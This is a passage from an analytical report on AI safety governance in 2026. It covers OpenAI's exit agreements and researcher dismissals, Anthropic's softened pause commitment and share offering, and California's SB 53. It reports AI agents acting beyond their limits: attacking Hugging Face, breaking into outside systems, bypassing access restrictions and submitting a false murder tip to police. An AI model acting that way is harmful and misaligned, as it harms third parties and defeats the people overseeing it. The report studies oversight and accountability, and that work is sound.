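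The argument can hold even if OpenAI is getting better at safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten failures a year, each causing $1 million of damage. It learns from them and cuts the number to two, but its models become so capable that each failure now causes $20 million of damage. Annual damage has risen from $10 million to $40 million. If a failure is irreversible, the company might also never get the chance to learn from it.

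Every industry with a good safety record has learned partly from its failures, though. Airlines and regulators still do, through reporting schemes that let them learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. Early signals gave OpenAI the same opportunity from May onwards, but it did not respond in time. The July attack was therefore a failure even by the standards of trial and error, because less harmful errors had already happened. Better reporting and monitoring would answer part of Robinson's criticism. They would not help with dangers that give no early sign, and his argument is the stronger one for such dangers.

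Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow from industries that must avoid large failures. He recommended "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). In the Chinese version of the essay published by 华尔街见闻, he also asked that, before building much stronger models, companies develop ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He said he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns.

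One employee cannot know everyone's background in a company that size, and OpenAI could hire people with this kind of experience. Such experience is not enough, since Boeing and NASA had plenty of people with it. Robinson's account of the working day is harder to dismiss. He described clever people who were always rushing and seldom had time to consider major changes. Starliner's managers, always a few months from a launch, had the same difficulty.

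Robinson knew the formal system well and had no obvious reason to disparage a framework he had drafted. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. It had also given some power to a well-known critic, Paul Christiano, who joined its Safety and Security Committee on September 9. Christiano once led the company's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and had warned that AI's rapid acceleration could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

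Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. OpenAI's leaders have since made a similar point in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. They proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits, but have not yet said exactly where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

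## OpenAI: exit agreements, dismissals and staff willingness to speak

Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had put their worries about monitoring in writing. Whether others do the same depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. OpenAI's staff can have a lot to lose, because much of their pay comes as a stake in the company.

### The exit agreements of 2024

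In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign the exit agreement. He told The New York Times that he had expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, by refusing. Few people would give up that much. Outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

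OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but it would have had no reason to do so if the threat kept everyone quiet. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' vested equity.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Members of Congress later asked whether OpenAI could still bar former staff from tender offers, the occasional private sales in which they could sell their equity. OpenAI did not answer that question, replying instead that it had never cancelled vested equity.

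Jan Leike resigned the week Vox published its first story. He had co-led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike was well known and soon joined Anthropic. A junior engineer with no other offer would risk much more by writing the same thing.

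In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.

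Last, they asked companies not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This is the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee would presumably decide when the other routes had failed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, two months before Vox's story. At that time it was promising staff a safe way to report while its exit agreements put at risk the savings of anyone who criticised it after leaving. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation, lists internal contacts, and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. OpenAI did not adopt the letter's last request.

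These changes were an improvement because they removed a specific financial threat, but they could do less about other reasons for keeping quiet. In August 2024 Kokotajlo described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He had left four months earlier, so his account is better evidence about the period before the reforms than about their effect.

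Staff also had to guess at the company's reasons for several dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

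In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### Three researchers dismissed

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases. OpenAI had published its plans for that programme three days before the news of her dismissal.

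OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It mentioned "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

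The researchers gave their own accounts in posts on X and in a four-page letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on October 8.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the attack | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
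| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, without specifying what he had said or when. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their contact with the group was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

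Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what the two sides have published. The researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably, and they may not know everything the company's investigation found. OpenAI has made a serious accusation without offering evidence that outsiders can examine.

#### The letter to the oversight bodies

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for a September 1 article in The Information about Astra, OpenAI's new model. The article concerned a technique that might make it harder to monitor a model's reasoning. They had been working with other companies on limits to such techniques, and they wrote that the article had undermined that work.

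They also said they had acted "within the working norms of the time". METR's investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the work. They wrote that if OpenAI now treated last month's normal conduct as grounds for dismissal, everyone there would be "left guessing where the line is".

They spoke warmly of the company before October, saying that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, so this is fairly good evidence that their part of OpenAI had been open. Other parts of the company may have been less so. Most of the staff who complained to reporters about security, for example, did so anonymously.

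The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise of lasting access for outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

That agreement is a little awkward for OpenAI, because staff would not seem to need a new statement of what they may do if its policies were as clear as it says. But both positions could be right, since a rule against sharing certain documents can be clear even if the rules for a long investigation with outsiders are not.

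By December 2026 there was no obvious public reply from any of the three oversight bodies. The Safety and Security Committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of an unsafe model (Fortune, 2025), but it is much less clear whether it can review a dismissal. At Watts Bar, the US nuclear regulator's 2009 order required the plant's owner to check any proposed action against an employee before taking it, including how it might look to other workers. A similar check by someone outside management could have tested OpenAI's evidence without publishing it.

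### Why a justified dismissal can still frighten people

Suppose an OpenAI engineer is deciding whether to object to a rushed test. She thinks objecting carries a 2% risk of losing her job if the company is honest about the dismissals, and a 20% risk if it used information rules as a pretext. (The numbers are invented.) If she considers the two explanations equally likely, she would estimate the risk at 11%. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company is lying, her estimate would be 3.8%, still nearly double the 2% she would expect if she trusted the company completely.

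An 11% risk of losing $2 million in pay and equity is an expected loss of $220,000, compared with $40,000 at 2%. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, she would still be more likely to keep quiet, because she can't see them. She would also bear all the losses from speaking, while most of the benefit of a safer test would go to other people.

Unclear rules can lead even staff who trust OpenAI to avoid some conversations that it would have permitted, because people who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably be overcautious. During the summer's investigation, METR had to point out that its data were incomplete before OpenAI supplied a fuller set. The next employee in Korbak's position might send less, or wait for a lawyer to approve each message. James Reason's idea of a just culture depends on staff knowing in advance which conduct an employer will punish.

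Forlini quoted Wang's warning to former colleagues: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Wang has an interest in this reading, but colleagues could become more careful without being sure she is right. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

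#### What OpenAI has to keep secret

OpenAI also has information it should protect. An account of how agents broke into another company may describe security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Details of a new model could help a rival or a foreign government, and an executive's inbox may contain personal information about other employees. OpenAI's staff had complained for years that it guarded its secrets badly. If the company never punished safety staff for breaches, anybody could excuse a leak by calling it a safety concern.

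Safety researchers may also be more likely than other staff to break such rules because their work brings them into contact with outsiders. Someone who speaks to METR every day has many more chances to share the wrong document than an engineer who speaks only to colleagues. Several disputed dismissals of safety staff are therefore not enough to show that OpenAI targets people for their views.

Confidentiality and employees' privacy are good reasons not to publish the details of a case, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from the person concerned. If Korbak's account is right, he received no written reasons and could not answer specific allegations. OpenAI could have put its evidence to each researcher privately, let them respond, and asked an independent person to tell staff whether the process had been fair. That would not have satisfied everyone, but it would have given staff more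 reliable information than rumours.

#### How to find out whether staff are afraid

The claim that colleagues have become afraid rests mainly on the accounts of three former OpenAI employees. The claim is plausible, but their accounts do not show how widespread the fear is. OpenAI does not appear to have published a staff survey that could show this.

The Watts Bar interviews are a useful model for surveying AI companies because the consultants chose the operators at random and asked about fear of retaliation as well as willingness to report. A survey that relied on volunteers could attract mostly people with a grievance, and one run by a company's own managers might miss the most frightened staff. The survey would also need to ask separately whether staff know about a reporting channel, trust it and have used it, since many Boeing employees knew about the company's reporting portal but did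 not trust it.

### The petition signed by 394 employees

OpenAI's staff have spoken up in large numbers. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. The petition's website lists 1,171 signatories. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

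Some also commented under their own names. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the company, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously.

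But signing this petition took little courage. The signatories addressed the government and did not accuse their employer of anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also officially supported the idea, saying in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might at some point need to pace the development of the most advanced models.

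An employee who signs with hundreds of others is also hard to single out. The two who emailed executives about monitoring lacked that protection, and their request could delay a release.

Senior people could say more on their own. In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It is a good sign that he could publish this, but junior staff may reasonably doubt that they could write the same about a particular test that their manager wanted to finish.

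The petition and Pachocki's essay came before the October dismissals. They show that staff could discuss the dangers of AI openly that summer, but they are weaker evidence about how safe it was to oppose a decision management had already made, or how safe it is now.

### Whether to leave or stay

On October 8, the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit.

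At least four senior people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn.

Leaving has several advantages. The company loses skilled work and the credibility it gains from employing respected safety researchers. A resignation can also get attention that an internal memo would not. Robinson's criticisms reached far more people after he resigned than they could have inside OpenAI. Someone who leaves can still work on safety at a university, a government institute or a group such as METR, where no manager at an AI company decides their pay.

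The main argument for staying at OpenAI is that outsiders often learn about a danger too late. OpenAI's employees knew that monitoring was weak months before the attack, while Hugging Face found out when agents broke in. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The group had more reason than most to tell their former coworkers to quit, but urged them to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

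Departures can also make a company less careful without the company deciding to be, because they change who is left. Suppose four people on a team of ten would object to a rushed release. If three of them resign and their replacements wouldn't object, the one remaining dissenter will find it harder to speak, and managers will find it easier to treat the objection as one employee's eccentric view.

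Whether to stay or leave depends mostly on whether someone inside can still change decisions. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that safety concerns could sometimes stop work, at least when the company was under heavy public scrutiny. The executives' reported answer to the emails about monitoring suggests that, without that scrutiny, such concerns often could not. A researcher who can delay a dangerous test probably does more good by staying, but one who writes careful reports that nobody acts on may mainly be making the company look safer than it is.

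People are not well placed to judge whether their own decision to stay or leave was right. Staff with valuable equity have a financial reason to believe that they are useful where they are, and those who have left have a reason to believe that staying was hopeless. Leaving is also easy to put off because another important model is always coming. One practical answer is for staff to decide in advance what would count as failure, such as managers rejecting a second serious warning without examining it, and to tell a trusted colleague what they decided.

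## Anthropic: voluntary commitments under commercial pressure

In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and nine months later it sold shares to the public.

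### Who can stop a release

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model is safe enough. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues, and then Amodei and the officer rule on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The officer also approves each decision to develop or deploy a model. An officer who refused approval could probably hold up a release, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and the officer would be opposing the head of the company.

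The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally receive a Risk Report only after that decision. Both must approve the report, however, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such veto. But Risk Reports do not accompany each release, so Anthropic could release a model weeks or months before the trustees vote on the report that covers it. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, which the trustees do not have to approve.

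The trust's main power is over board seats. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares. Trustees who objected to a release could replace directors, and the new board could then replace Amodei, but the release would happen long before this process was finished.

Others can overrule the trust. In June, before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees side with them.

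| Who | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve or refuse a release | The board, by replacing the chief executive |
| Board | Change the policy; reject a Risk Report that relies on comparisons with rivals | The trust, by replacing most of the directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reject the same reports; order an outside review; choose most of the directors | Founders and employees acting together |
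| Public shareholders | Vote on ordinary matters and the remaining directors | The founders, who hold 50.1% of those votes |

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect those who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, it also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). The policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns, so the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI dropped in 2024 would breach it.

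On paper, this reporting channel is better than the ones at Boeing and Watts Bar. But it covers breaches of the policy, which now contains fewer firm obligations. Before February 2026, an employee who thought a model lacked adequate safeguards could report its release as a violation, whereas the same release might now comply with the policy. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not judge the outcomes.

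### The promise to pause

| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures cannot keep up |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | To deploy a model that passes a danger threshold only with the required safeguards or, if they are not ready, to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | To recommend safeguards for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone, and to delay only in certain competitive situations |

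The first wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*, and the second from the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 text was already softer than the original because it let Anthropic use temporary measures while finishing the required ones. But it still set a level of risk that Anthropic had to meet whatever its rivals did.

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations, and only if the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, and that delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic cannot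 yet do the same.

Neither covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it added a sentence in April to make this clear. The policy now says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

### What a pause achieves if competitors continue

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged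 that this situation had not yet arisen, but withdrew the promise in case keeping it became harmful.

The argument that a careful company's pause would make things worse depends on how its competitors would respond. In an invented example, three companies build similar models. The careful one adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk of a catastrophe and the other two add one point each, for a total of 2.4. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2. The pause increases the total risk only if it causes the other two to add, on average, more than 0.2 extra points each. That could happen if they stopped copying the careful company's safeguards, or if they grew faster by taking its customers.

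So Anthropic has to believe that its presence among the leading companies makes its rivals a good deal safer. This may be true, since other companies published similar frameworks after Anthropic's. But the effect is very hard to measure, and a company that earns billions of dollars by staying in the lead is badly placed to judge it.

The argument is also much stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for 11 days in September 2026 while its rivals carried on. Anthropic would lose little influence by promising to stop for two weeks after a serious failure, but its current policy doesn't include such a promise.

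### Whether the old promise was ever a control

A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it hurts most when competitors are close behind. Critics therefore argue that a commitment the company would drop under competitive pressure was never a control. A refinery that would shut down a dangerous unit only if every other refinery did the same would not have a useful shutdown rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because one refinery's explosion does not depend on how its competitors behave, whereas a careless rival's AI could harm everyone. But some of the harm from Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic's own tests, and competition does not make that harm more acceptable.

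Some critics had doubted the promise long before 2026. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it had been misleading in practice. The critic did not expect the company to pause and wait until its safeguards were sufficient.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed", and thought it would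 be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Anthropic had adjusted its rules to fit its practice before. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses, all of which it considered low-risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. The reasons were sensible, because hurried tests can be worse than late ones, but the changes show how easily a company can loosen a rule it wrote for itself. To its credit, Anthropic found these lapses itself and published them voluntarily.

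The old promise probably did some good, even though it never stopped a model. Anthropic says the policy forced it to prioritise safety work, and the company did introduce protections against chemical and biological misuse that the policy had called for. A deadline can have that effect even if managers would eventually have moved it. In the new policy, Anthropic tries to preserve the effect by publishing a list of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It promises to avoid weakening a goal simply because the company cannot meet it.

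The critics are right that the promise was a weak constraint, and Anthropic's new wording describes more honestly what the company would do. But an employee who wants to delay a release can no longer cite that promise. The old policy required Anthropic to have its safeguards ready first, so objectors did not bear the entire burden of proof, unlike those at Watts Bar and NASA.

### A false tip about a murder

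On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there.

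Nobody at the police department noticed the tip until Anthropic told them about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

Anthropic made the case public on October 9, when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper also describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

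| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system during a cybersecurity test |
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three other break-ins, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts |
| August | Anthropic finds the January break-in |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January break-in, after searching about 481 million transcripts |
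| October 7 | Anthropic tells Philadelphia police about the tip |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report on unintended actions |

The police heard about the tip 81 days after Claude sent it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If so, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and it told the police within 19 days of finding out.

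That is a serious weakness. A false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. A spam filter, not Anthropic, prevented this. Under the hazard ratings that airlines use, the event would not count as trivial just because it caused no harm. A reviewer could have foreseen before the test that a model working on random web pages would eventually find a form whose submission had real consequences.

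The same evidence counts in Anthropic's favour. The police did not know about the tip and would probably never have traced it to an AI company. Anthropic could have kept quiet with little risk of exposure, but it told the police and the public. OpenAI, by contrast, learned about its agents' attack only after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

Anthropic's searches also improved once outsiders were involved. Its July search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. Staff therefore uncovered a seven-month-old break-in by preparing for an outside review, before the reviewers had reported anything. Anthropic then widened its search more than three-thousandfold, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts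 that a first scan flagged. In September Anthropic reported no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. The October cases do not contradict that statement, because Anthropic considers them much less severe, but a search for break-ins evidently does not find every action that an outsider would want to know about.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the summer's break-ins partly to Claude's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both tendencies when it released earlier models. The tests that led to the four break-ins also had an internet connection, which Anthropic didn't know about, because a testing partner had set them up wrongly.

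After the October cases, Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access is more dependable because it works even if the training fails. Anthropic could have done this ten weeks earlier, when it disclosed the first break-ins, although that would still have been too late to stop Claude from sending the Philadelphia tip.

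These incidents are better evidence about how problems are detected than about how they are escalated. No employee is publicly known to have warned about the tests beforehand, so the incidents do not show how Anthropic's managers would have treated such a warning.

### After the share offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says this legal form allows directors to pursue all of these together. Directors can therefore justify a costly delay, but the duty does not specify when they should order one. Axios' *Anthropic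 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty could lead some investors to discount the stock.

New shareholders cannot vote the safety rules away, because the trust chooses most of the directors and the founders control the other votes. Commercial pressure is more likely to come through spending. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that a November 2 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and investors are betting that it will keep growing quickly.

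A company with such commitments has to pay for its computers whether or not it releases a model. If a postponed release reduced revenue by a hypothetical 10% for one month, Anthropic would lose about $570 million, roughly as much as its operating loss for the third quarter. It could afford that, since Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, but executives would have to explain the shortfall to investors, and employees who own shares would see the effect on the share price. They therefore face financial pressure to release on time even without a bonus formula like the one at Texas City.

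Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The Responsible Scaling Policy calls for some of its strictest safeguards once that same capability dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic would then face its most important safety decision just as it achieved its main commercial goal. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Companies write such filings for investors and lawyers, so the tone is weak evidence of how managers would behave.

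### Coxon's resignation and the "not a safe AI company" statement

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to AI risk rose sharply afterwards.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. His comment suggests that senior staff can discuss the dangers frankly while they work there. Like the petition that OpenAI employees signed that summer, it is weaker evidence of whether a junior colleague could safely try to stop a particular release. Coxon's resignation does not settle that either, because it is unclear whether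 Coxon first tried to change a decision from inside.

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers said more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

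Anthropic's policy already contained its answer to both charges, which was that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones, and that Anthropic can still pause if it thinks it should. The first argument is a reason to keep building, but it is a poor answer to the charge of racing, because a company could stay close to the front without trying to be first. The second relies on public trust in Anthropic's judgement, which the original promise was supposed to make less necessary.

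The number of signatures is hard to interpret because the signatories want different things. Some want AI development to slow down, while others are accelerationists, who want it to go faster and presumably do not want Anthropic to pause. They could all agree that the company's warnings do not match its conduct but disagree about which it should change. Investors were apparently not deterred, since the shares rose 17% on their first day.

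## Laws that protect or compel reporting at AI companies

Anthropic's promise to pause was self-imposed, so the company could withdraw it. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state also protects some of their staff when they report a danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

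According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. An earlier draft would have required companies to have yearly outside audits from 2030 to check that they followed their own safety rules. The governor signed the act in September 2025 without that requirement, so the state relies more on employees to tell it when a company breaks those rules.

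### Which employees and which dangers

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes an evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities. It probably leaves out a product engineer who discovers a danger during other work, and the definition does not mention contractors or former staff.

Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that an employer has broken the law. SB 53 helps them indirectly, because a large developer that breaches its own framework now breaks the law. An engineer who reports an unmonitored test is reporting a violation if the framework requires monitoring every test, but may just be disagreeing with a manager if it requires monitoring only "where appropriate". Companies therefore partly decide how well the law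 protects their staff. They can also weaken a framework at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A covered employee can report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

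- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, and nobody has to have been hurt yet, but the danger must meet a high threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An employee who had predicted that and nothing worse might not have qualified under the danger clause.

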